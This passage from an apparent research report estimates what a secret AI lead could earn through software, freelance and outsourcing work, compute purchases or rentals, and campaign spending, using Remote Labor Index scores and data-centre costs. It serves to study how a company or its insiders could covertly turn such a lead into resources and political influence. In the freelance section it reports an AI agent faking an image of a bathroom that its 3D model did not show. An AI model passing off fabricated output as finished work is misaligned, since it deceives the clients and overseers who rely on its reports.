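Past growth may be a poor guide to how fast revenue would grow from a product far better than anything rivals sell. Forecasters have already underestimated Anthropic. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* called extrapolating recent growth aggressive. It noted that Anthropic's growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly expected slower growth in 2026 than the trend implied. Anthropic's run rate then grew ninefold in ten months, a pace of about fourteenfold a year.

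Anthropic also showed that a company can win thousands of large customers at once. The number of its customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. Procurement delays each sale, but any number of buyers can go through it at the same time. An AI could answer every security questionnaire on the day it arrived, move customers' data out of their old software, and offer to charge only if the new product saved money. Buyers might shorten their procedures for a product that halved their costs.

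In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic's run rate doubled about every two months. If a secret product launched after one month with a run rate of $100 million and grew at that pace for the rest of the year, it would bring in $1.1 billion, about twice as much as at Cursor's pace. Starting at $1 billion would raise the total to $11 billion. With either starting run rate, the faster growth hardly changes the two-month total because it has so little time to compound.

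A company growing on that scale would struggle to keep its AI lead secret. Customers who pay billions of dollars for new software talk about it, and rivals buy copies to find out why it is so good, so higher sales would expose the lead sooner. If one company suddenly released several products years ahead of their competitors, other AI developers would probably guess the reason and might redirect their research.

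## Freelance and outsourcing markets: what contract work could pay

In contract work, the client describes the job and agrees to a price before the work starts, so the contractor doesn't have to guess what customers want. As with finished software, the client never needs access to the model. Freelancers find single jobs through online marketplaces such as Upwork. Outsourcing companies take over larger functions, such as maintaining a bank's software, often for years.

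### What AI agents can already do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, models that can use a computer and work through many steps on their own, could do real freelance jobs. The researchers bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and assembled 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project contains the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The average price was $633 and the median was $200. The freelancers took 28.9 hours on average, so they earned about $22 an hour.

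Three judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. An agent's score is the percentage of projects it passes. Pairs of judges agreed 94 per cent of the time.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Within eight months, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

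Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. But a contractor would provide these conditions too, so the later scores are the better guide to what an agent could earn.

The agents are still poor judges of finished work. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't show. A contractor relying on such an agent would have to either pay people to check its work or send clients a lot of bad work.

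Agents scored no lower on this test's longer projects and, if anything, did slightly better on those that had taken people more time. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to freelance work. A lead that let a model handle software tasks ten times as long might not help it transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly but current models still can't do well.

Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out programming the back end, the part of software that users don't see, because their judges couldn't easily assess it. Outsourcing companies do a lot of all three. The score may overstate how well an agent would manage a long outsourcing contract, but it probably understates how much of the programming the agent could do, since engineers have already used AI to rewrite very large programs in weeks. A secret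 model several months ahead of Fable 5.2 could plausibly complete most of the projects in the index.

### How much clients spend

Upwork is the smallest of the markets considered here. It had 763,000 active clients in June, who spent an average of $5,230 each over a year, or about $4 billion in total (Upwork, 2026). Clients spent $914 million in the third quarter, or about $3.7 billion a year at that pace (Upwork, 2026).

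India exported $147 billion of IT services in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The figure comes from a central bank survey and excludes $56 billion of other outsourced office work. More than half of India's software and office services exports go to the United States.

An outside supplier could compete for only part of this, because multinational companies give some work to their own centres in India without putting it out to tender. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) suggests that these centres may be taking work from independent suppliers. The combined revenue of the ten largest listed Indian IT companies grew by only 3.6 per cent over the year, to $93.3 billion, while software exports grew by 12.8 per cent.

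The research company Gartner forecasts that customers worldwide will spend $1,557 billion on IT services in 2026, not including the cost of renting cloud computers (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*).

| Market | Spending per year | Likely time from first contact to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork | $3.7 billion | Three to four weeks |
| India's IT services exports | $147 billion | Seven to nine months for a large contract |
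| IT services worldwide | $1,557 billion | Weeks for a small job, seven months or more for a large one |

### How long the money takes to arrive

Freelance work pays quickly. Upwork now has a service that connects clients with freelancers who are online and ready to start immediately. At the end of June, Upwork was holding $193 million of clients' money in escrow for freelancers, equal to about 18 days of client spending at roughly $10.8 million a day. If winning a job takes a few days and the AI does the work in one, a contractor might receive its first payment within a month.

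A large outsourcing contract takes much longer to bring in money. Suppose a bank wants a supplier to maintain its software for $100 million a year, and invites bids on 1 January. It gives bidders until mid-February, compares offers and checks security until the end of March, and signs a contract on 30 April. The new supplier needs two months to learn the systems from the old one, so it starts work on 1 July. It sends its first monthly invoice on 31 July, and the bank has 60 days to pay. The first $8.3 million arrives on 29 September, almost nine months after the bank invited bids.

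AI could shorten the handover from two months to two weeks by reading all the code and documents at once. Work would then start in mid-May, and the first payment would arrive on 30 July. The bank controls almost all the remaining delay. A supplier whose lead began on the day of the tender would receive nothing in the first six months and about $46 million in the first twelve.

The holder could avoid the tender fastest by working for a company that already has contracts. If the ten large Indian companies passed on 1 per cent of their work at full price, the holder would earn about $78 million a month. If the first payment arrived after three months, it would have received about $230 million after six. But the Indian companies would want part of the price, and their clients might have to approve a new subcontractor with access to their systems.

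### A tenth of Upwork and one per cent of India's exports

In the first half of 2026, clients spent $1.95 billion on Upwork. A contractor with a tenth of that business would have billed $195 million. Upwork's revenue is about a fifth of what clients spend, so the contractor would have kept roughly $156 million before its own costs.

At the index's average price of $633, this would mean about 308,000 projects, or 1,700 a day. Even if each project took an agent 24 hours, 1,700 agents working in parallel could do them all. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents on a single job.

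One per cent of India's IT services exports over six months would be $735 million. News Arena India reports industry figures of 5.95 million workers and $297 billion in revenue in the previous financial year, or about $50,000 per worker. At that rate, the holder would have to replace about 29,000 people to earn $735 million in six months. If each works 2,000 hours a year, their labour sells for about $25 an hour, close to the $22 that freelancers in the index earned. If the AI could do outsourced work as quickly as freelance projects, about 6,400 agents could do the work of those 29,000 people.

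Finding enough agents is therefore much easier than finding enough clients. A tenth of Upwork's spending comes from about 76,000 average clients, all of whom would have to choose the same new contractor. The freelancers who supplied work for the index had each completed an average of 89 jobs and earned an average of about $23,000 on Upwork. In six months, the contractor would have to bill as much as more than 8,000 such freelancers had earned in their whole time on the site, which Upwork would certainly notice.

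Outsourcing is a larger market, but suppliers usually grow slowly in it. The ten largest Indian outsourcing companies added a combined $3.2 billion of revenue in their latest financial year. A newcomer with revenue equal to 1 per cent of India's IT services exports would earn $1.47 billion a year, almost half of that increase. Even in their best long period, from 2006 to 2018, the ten companies grew by only about 15 per cent a year. A newcomer could offer lower prices and much faster work, but clients would still have to trust it with critical systems.

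### Falling prices

AI is already changing what clients buy. Upwork says simpler work is moving to automation, and spending on the site fell by 4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The remaining clients each spent more, and contracts worth at least $100,000 grew by 7 per cent in the year to the third quarter. NITI Aayog's *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank, lists AI automation among the reasons growth in India's technology services has slowed to 4 or 5 per cent a year.

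A client who can get acceptable work from a public model has little reason to pay a contractor much more than the model costs. The secret model can earn a full human price only on jobs that public models fail, and the number of those jobs falls with each better public release. Fable 5.2 still fails 59 per cent of projects in the index, so plenty of these jobs remain for now.

The contractor might also have to cut prices to win so many clients quickly. Suppose an average project costs $150 in compute. At a price of $633, the contractor makes a profit of $483 per project, but at half that price it makes only $166. It would then need almost three times as many projects to make the same profit. As the price approaches the cost of compute, even a very large number of projects would make almost no profit.

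### Income per chip-hour

Whether the work is worth doing also depends on what else the chips could earn. Let *P* be the price of a project, *q* the fraction of attempts that clients accept and *h* the number of chip-hours each attempt takes. Then

income per chip-hour = *q*·*P*/*h*

If *B* is the cost of renting those chips, each dollar of rent brings in *q*·*P*/*B* dollars. The work covers its compute costs only if this is above 1.

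The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, and chose the limit so that most projects would finish below it. These amounts reflect what AI companies charge customers, so they overstate the cost of the chips alone. As a cautious estimate, if each attempt uses the full $150 and a chip rents for an assumed round price of $3 an hour, each attempt takes 50 chip-hours.

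| Work that clients accept | Price per project | Income per attempt | Income per chip-hour | Income per dollar of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $633 | $100 | $2.00 | $0.67 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $633 | $261 | $5.20 | $1.70 |
| All of it | $633 | $633 | $12.70 | $4.20 |
| All of it, at half price | $316 | $316 | $6.30 | $2.10 |

Fable 5 would have lost money if it had attempted every project, because it would also have paid for the failed attempts. Fable 5.2 might make a profit, but it could lose money even before Upwork's fee. The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of their total value, because the ones it could do were cheap. If Fable 5.2's successes were skewed towards cheap projects to the same degree, it would earn about $125 per attempt, less than the assumed cost.

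A secret model that could do all the work would bring in about four times what Anthropic charges customers for access to its model, for the same compute. This supports the argument by Stix and colleagues that using a very capable AI can pay better than licensing it, as long as the holder can find enough work.

A large AI company has more than enough chips for any share of the market it could win soon, so chips would become the main limit only if clients were willing to hand over a large part of the market. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. At $150 of compute per project, all the work on Upwork would take about $0.9 billion of compute a year. India's IT services exports are worth $147 billion. Doing 1% of that work would take about $0.35 billion of compute, and doing all of it would take $35 billion, close to all of Anthropic's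 compute spending. The world's IT services would take about $370 billion.

This also limits what advanced AI could earn from contract work, despite claims that it could earn trillions. If Anthropic used all the chips it pays for to do contract work, and clients accepted everything at full price, it would bring in about $170 billion a year. Allowing for the markup in its model prices could raise the figure to about $290 billion. A developer would need several times as many chips, or much better-paid work, to reach $1 trillion.

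The same limit applies to every route but matters less for some. A seller of finished software needs AI chips mainly to write it. A trading fund that made $10 billion a year would earn ten times what it spent on compute, even if it spent $1 billion. A contracting business needs more chips for every additional hour of labour it sells.

### Contract income in each window

In a generous estimate, the company starts receiving payments for a tenth of Upwork's business after one month. It also wins 1 per cent of India's IT services exports through tenders that open on the first day and follow the faster of the two contract schedules.

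| Cash received by the end of | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Upwork, after fees | $0.03 billion | $0.13 billion | $0.29 billion |
| One per cent of India's IT services exports | 0 | 0 | $0.67 billion |
| Total before compute | $0.03 billion | $0.13 billion | $0.96 billion |

Compute would cost roughly a quarter to a third of the twelve-month total. The remainder would be less than a tenth of what a new trading fund might earn in a year at full size, and the company would need tens of thousands of clients to earn it. In the shorter windows, the size of Upwork limits income because larger contracts don't pay in time. Over twelve months, income depends mostly on how many large clients sign early in the year.

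Freelance work is more attractive to insiders, because it requires very little starting capital and the first income can pay for later compute. If they won 1 per cent of Upwork's business from the second month, they would receive about $3 million within two months, $13 million within six and $29 million within twelve, before paying for compute. The twelve-month total is more than the $5 million that a small secret software product might bring in over a year. But they would have to complete about 170 projects a day, using some $26,000 of compute, and keep thousands of clients satisfied with no company name to rely on.

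## Colossus 2 and Stargate: the price of a frontier compute buildout

Someone who made billions of dollars from a secret AI lead would have good reason to spend the money on chips and data centres, which keep working after the lead has ended and which an AI company needs to develop its next model. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are two of the largest AI data centres in operation, and their costs and construction dates are unusually well documented.

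### The two sites

Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It mainly measures size by IT power, the electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically about 1.3 times IT power. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

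| | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First chips running | October 2025, after 8 months | September 2025, after 16 months |
| Latest estimate of working IT power | 946 MW, reached after 15 months | 824 MW, reached after 29 months |
| Estimated cost so far | $35.8 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Planned IT power | 1,531 MW in early 2027, for $58.0 billion | 824 MW (complete) |
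| Owner of the chips | SpaceX | Oracle |
| Users | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | OpenAI |

SpaceX acquired Colossus 2 when it merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Work started next to an existing building, which helps explain why it went quickly. SpaceX paid with cash and borrowing. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, the company spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and facilities in the first quarter of 2026, while its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion. It ended the quarter with $29.1 billion of debt. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's cost rose by $9.5 billion between mid-January and early April, which fits SpaceX's reported spending fairly well.

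The Abilene data centre is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme led by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Several companies share the cost of the data centre, one of the world's largest, so OpenAI did not have to buy it. The start-up Crusoe built the site, and Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $12 billion, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as partners. Oracle has a 15-year lease, gentic.news reports, and owns the chips that OpenAI uses.

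### What a gigawatt costs

Dividing cost by IT power gives about $38 billion per gigawatt for both sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives the same ratio for another Stargate site in Texas, which is still under construction. Epoch AI has evidently applied nearly the same cost per megawatt to all three sites, so their agreement doesn't confirm the price.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Most of the difference comes from which kind of power is counted. Colossus 2 has about 830 MW of server power, so its $35.8 billion cost comes to $43 billion per gigawatt on that measure.

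Financing deals provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for Anthropic's use. Other investors lent $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, these loans come to as much as $45 billion per gigawatt, and the data centres' developers may have added their own money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. A price of $38 billion per gigawatt is therefore reasonable but may be too low.

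Epoch AI's 2025 estimate assigned 68 per cent of the cost to IT hardware. The research firm Bernstein, whose figures appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts generators and turbines at about 6 per cent, transformers at 5 per cent and backup power supplies at 4 per cent. Combining the two gives a rough division:

| Part of the cost | Share | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
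| Chips, servers and network equipment | 68% | $26 billion |
| Power equipment | 15% | $6 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, labour and land | 17% | $6 billion |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a similar split in its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, with 65 per cent going to servers and network equipment and 35 per cent to data centres. A site that generates all its own electricity would cost more. SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, according to The Decoder.

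### What the largest companies spend

The secret holder would compete for chips and sites with companies that spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend $1 billion in less than 11 hours, $10 billion in just over four days and $40 billion in two and a half weeks.

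This spending has risen quickly. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which appears to count a slightly wider group of companies, gives $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Not all of the spending goes to AI, but $730 billion would buy about 19 GW at $38 billion per GW.

Even these companies can no longer pay for all their spending from income. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23 per cent. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' November article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing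 surges*. That sum would pay for almost 8 GW.

### What $1 billion, $10 billion and $40 billion would buy

A buyer with *D* dollars, who has to pay a fraction *d* of the cost in advance and borrows the rest, can buy

capacity = *D* / (*d*·*k*)

where *k* is the cost per gigawatt. Buying outright means that *d* is 1. Meta offers a precedent for a much smaller down payment. It has committed to invest 20 per cent of the $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent once they open. With a *d* of 0.2, the same cash buys five times as much.

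The buyer then has to repay the loan. With equal yearly payments over *n* years at an interest rate of *r*,

yearly payment = *D* × ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Anthropic's TPU deal provides realistic financing terms. The lease lasts five years, and investors charged 8.5 per cent on the riskiest part of the debt and 5.75 per cent on most of the part that Broadcom, the supplier, had partly guaranteed. At 8.5 per cent over five years, the yearly payment is 1.02 times *D*.

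| Cash available | Bought outright | With a 20% down payment | Loan payments each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 26 MW | 130 MW | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | 260 MW | 1.3 GW | $10 billion |
| $40 billion | 1.05 GW | 5.3 GW | $41 billion |

A buyer who borrowed this much would have to pay an amount equal to the down payment every year for five years, and most of those payments would fall due after rivals had caught up. A longer loan on the buildings would reduce the payments somewhat. Renting out the compute or selling access to a model could cover them, but the buyer would then be running an ordinary AI business with a lot of debt.

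Epoch AI compares chips by expressing their computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. At Colossus 2's ratio of cost to computing power, $10 billion spent outright buys the equivalent of about 310,000 H100s. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 20 million that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). For $40 billion, the holder would get about 1.2 million, a large amount for one AI developer given that Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million.

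An established AI company may not need secret profits to buy compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. It has since obtained nearly $50 billion of debt financing without borrowing the money itself. A separate company borrows to buy the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Google provides similar support for the buildings.

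Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Introducing a discussion with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. Both may be right, because those companies can't borrow as easily as a leading AI developer backed by Google and Broadcom. A few insiders with no revenue or supplier to support them would find borrowing even harder.

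### How long it takes to turn money into compute

Epoch AI found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. More money can shorten that time only if someone has chips, electricity and a suitable building to sell.

Other companies have already reserved much of the future supply. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including equipment and energy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, yet customers were still asking for more (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch*). Microsoft had to cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings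 are a crucial report card*). Even Anthropic's fully financed TPUs will arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year.

Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Colossus 2 ran for more than a year before it got its large grid connection. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported the connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional public power company, on 1 December 2026, 21 months after land clearing began. Musk said it would add almost 1 GW, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. New power stations take even longer. DiGangi's *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (2026) reports that TVA plans to open a 1.5 GW gas plant by 2032.

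xAI avoided the wait by generating its own electricity. In mid-2025 it bought a former power plant across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit, as The Decoder reports. The civil rights organisation NAACP later sued over nearly 30 turbines without permits, and SpaceX warned investors that a court order or the loss of a permit could harm its AI business. Turbines also take time to obtain. A supplier, Solaris, expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI only by the second quarter of 2027. At Abilene, the developers applied in January 2025 to build a 360.5 MW gas plant, according to Lockwood, and it looked complete in satellite images from March 2026.

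Buying a building that already has a roof would save months. Epoch AI generally assumes that chips start running 150 days after the roof is finished, the usual time for fitting out the interior and installing servers and networks. Someone who bought such a building on the first day of a six-month lead, with chips and electricity available, would have about one month left to use it. A cash buyer might find a site when another company changes its plans. For example, OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project.

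The holder would also have to make the money before spending it. Because most of the income arrives late in the window, a holder with a twelve-month lead might start building only as the lead ended. If it built as fast as these two sites, its first chips would start running 8 to 16 months later. The holder would still own the chips, but rivals would have grown by then too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months.

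Construction may be getting much faster. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction and plans to add about 13 GW in 2027. They consider this possible and say they have already identified more than 9 GW of the planned capacity. But SpaceX has experienced builders and can work on many sites at once, while a newcomer with the same money would have to start by finding land and placing orders.

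### Renting existing compute

Renting can provide compute within weeks if the owner has chips to spare. Anthropic signed a contract in May 2026 for capacity at Colossus 2 and its older neighbour, Colossus, and received the capacity in stages during May and June. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI usually rent reserved computing capacity instead of buying data centres.

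Each gigawatt of capacity at Colossus 2 powers about 460,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the round price assumed for contract work, renting them would cost about $12 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital and the declining value of the equipment. Epoch AI's assumptions put electricity at about $0.6 billion of this. The owner's cost would rise to about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted only three years.

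| Cash available | Rented for two months | Rented for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 500 MW | 83 MW |
| $10 billion | 5 GW | 830 MW |
| $40 billion | 20 GW | 3.3 GW |

The larger amounts are theoretical, since nobody has 5 GW of idle chips to rent out for two months. But renting is clearly a better way to get compute during a short lead than buying. For that long, $1 billion could rent about half as much compute as Colossus 2 has, while spending it on chips and buildings would get the holder under 3 per cent of Colossus 2's compute.

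Renting is a poor way to keep control of compute afterwards. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX develops competing models. Ending the contract would leave SpaceX with $15 billion a year in rent to replace, but while chips are scarce, it might find a new tenant more easily than Anthropic could find another gigawatt. A longer contract would offer more protection, but would commit the tenant to paying long after its lead had gone.

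A holder that buys compute with borrowed money could lose it by missing loan payments, just as a tenant could lose rented compute. The TPU investors, for example, can have the chips sold if Anthropic stops paying. Only a holder that paid in full would avoid both risks, but it would get the least compute for its money.

### Whether a little extra compute could be enough

A leader with better algorithms could do more with each chip, which these comparisons don't account for. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a secret holder had a tenfold advantage over rivals, its 26 MW would do the work of 260 MW of theirs, and its $10 billion of compute would do the work of $100 billion of theirs.

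Insiders would gain the most from this. With $10 million, they could rent about 380 chips for a year, or 10,000 for two weeks. A tenfold advantage would make those 10,000 chips equivalent to 100,000 ordinary ones, which is a lot of compute for a single experiment or training run. But Meta's forecast is about the cost of running a model that Meta calls very compute-intensive, and such a model may offer easy savings. Gains in training new models could be much smaller.

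Better algorithms make a company's existing chips more productive as well as its new ones, so adding 26 MW to 1 GW increases its total compute by 2.6 per cent however good the algorithms are. Extra compute is most useful when a shortage is holding up research, as it was at Anthropic, where testing ideas limited how much Mythos Preview sped up progress. But a company could get that compute much sooner by taking it from its own customers, though it would lose the revenue they bring in. Moving a tenth of Anthropic's compute to research, for example, would provide almost $4 billion worth a year without a new contract or building.

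## Campaign money in the United States: the price of political influence

Elon Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 US elections, less than 1 per cent of the cost of Colossus 2. He was the largest donor of that election, and within months he was directing job cuts across the federal government. In 2026 he gave more, and his party lost both houses of Congress. AI executives and investors also spent tens of millions of dollars that year, with mixed results. Political spending costs far less than compute, but its effects are much harder to predict.

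### What elections and lobbying cost

In the 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election. Super PACs are political committees that can accept any amount from a person or company, but they may not give money to candidates or coordinate their advertising with them, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Lobbying, which means paying people to argue a client's case to lawmakers and officials, also has no spending limit.

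OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money, projected that the 2024 federal elections would cost $15.9 billion, and counted a record $4.4 billion in federal lobbying spending that year. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that advertising alone passed $12 billion in the 2026 cycle, the first midterm to exceed a presidential cycle in ad spending.

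The table's figures for single donors and AI companies come from Cameron's *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (2026), Mesa's *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (2026), Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The last column shows how much compute the same money would buy at $38 billion per gigawatt.

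| Spending | Amount | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|---|
| All federal elections, 2024 | $15.9 billion | 420 MW |
| All federal lobbying, 2024 | $4.4 billion | 120 MW |
| Michael Bloomberg's run for president, 2020 | $1 billion | 26 MW |
| Musk, 2026 elections (to 14 October) | $446 million | 12 MW |
| Musk, 2024 elections | $291 million | 8 MW |
| AI super PACs, 2026 congressional races | $79 million | 2 MW |
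| Lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia, 2025 | $51 million | 1.3 MW |

The whole 2024 federal election cost less than half as much as Colossus 2 has so far. The 20 largest donors of 2026 gave about $2 billion in total, according to Mesa. A company with a few billion dollars in cash could outspend all of them combined.

### Musk's 2024 spending and the break with Trump

Most of Musk's 2024 money went to America PAC, a super PAC he founded that year to get Donald Trump's supporters to vote. It paid canvassers in closely contested states, and a recent FEC opinion allowed it to coordinate its canvassing with Trump's campaign. It gave $1 million a day to registered voters in those states who had signed its petition.

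Nobody knows whether this changed the result. Trump won Pennsylvania, the largest contested state, by about 120,000 votes, a margin that a good turnout operation might conceivably affect. But he also won all the other contested states, and his opponent's side spent more in total.

Musk gained an office through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created by executive order on 20 January 2025. Musk led it in practice without needing Senate confirmation. His staff gained access to payment and personnel systems at many agencies and helped dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency. Musk attended cabinet meetings while his companies held federal contracts worth billions of dollars.

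All this authority came from Trump, who could withdraw it. As a special government employee, Musk was also limited to 130 days of work a year, and he left at the end of May. The next day, Trump withdrew his nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA. Musk then attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill for adding to the national debt. On 5 June he claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, fell 14 per cent that day, cutting its value by about $150 billion, or about 500 times what Musk had spent on the election. Trump signed the bill a month later.

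The two men later made peace, and Trump nominated Isaacman again in November 2025. Musk had said in May that he would do "a lot less" political spending, but by October 2026 he had given Republican causes more than in 2024. According to Mesa, more than $200 million of this went to the Texas Senate race. Ken Paxton lost that race to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in Texas since 1988. Musk also campaigned for Paxton on X, which he had bought as Twitter for $44 billion in 2022.

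Musk's spending in Texas may have helped Talarico, who told voters that Musk was trying to buy the state and raised $64 million in the third quarter, against Paxton's $18 million. Cameron quotes law professor Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, who warns that large donations can repel voters. However, Democrats did very well nationwide in 2026, so Paxton might have lost by more without Musk's money. Democrats now control Congress and, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026), are preparing to examine Musk's companies and his work at DOGE.

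### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The spending figures come from FEC filings, as compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
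|---|---|---|
| Main funders | The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Fundraising announced by the network or its parent group | More than $140 million | More than $80 million |
| Super PAC spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races (by late October) |
| Largest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

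The announced totals are much larger than the spending. Leading the Future's announced total, from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), includes affiliated groups, one of which does not have to name its donors. Its super PACs reported raising only $80.8 million. Stan notes that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. He sought the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Public First outspent Leading the Future in that race, but Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore at most helped to defeat one critic. WYSU reports that the attacks seem mainly to have made Bores better known.

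After that primary in June, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The most that Leading the Future spent on a close general election was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

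No federal law overriding state AI rules has followed. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that attempts to limit those rules failed twice in Congress in 2025, and federal AI legislation was still stalled in July 2026. The members elected in November don't take office until January 2027, so it is too early to rule out an effect. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

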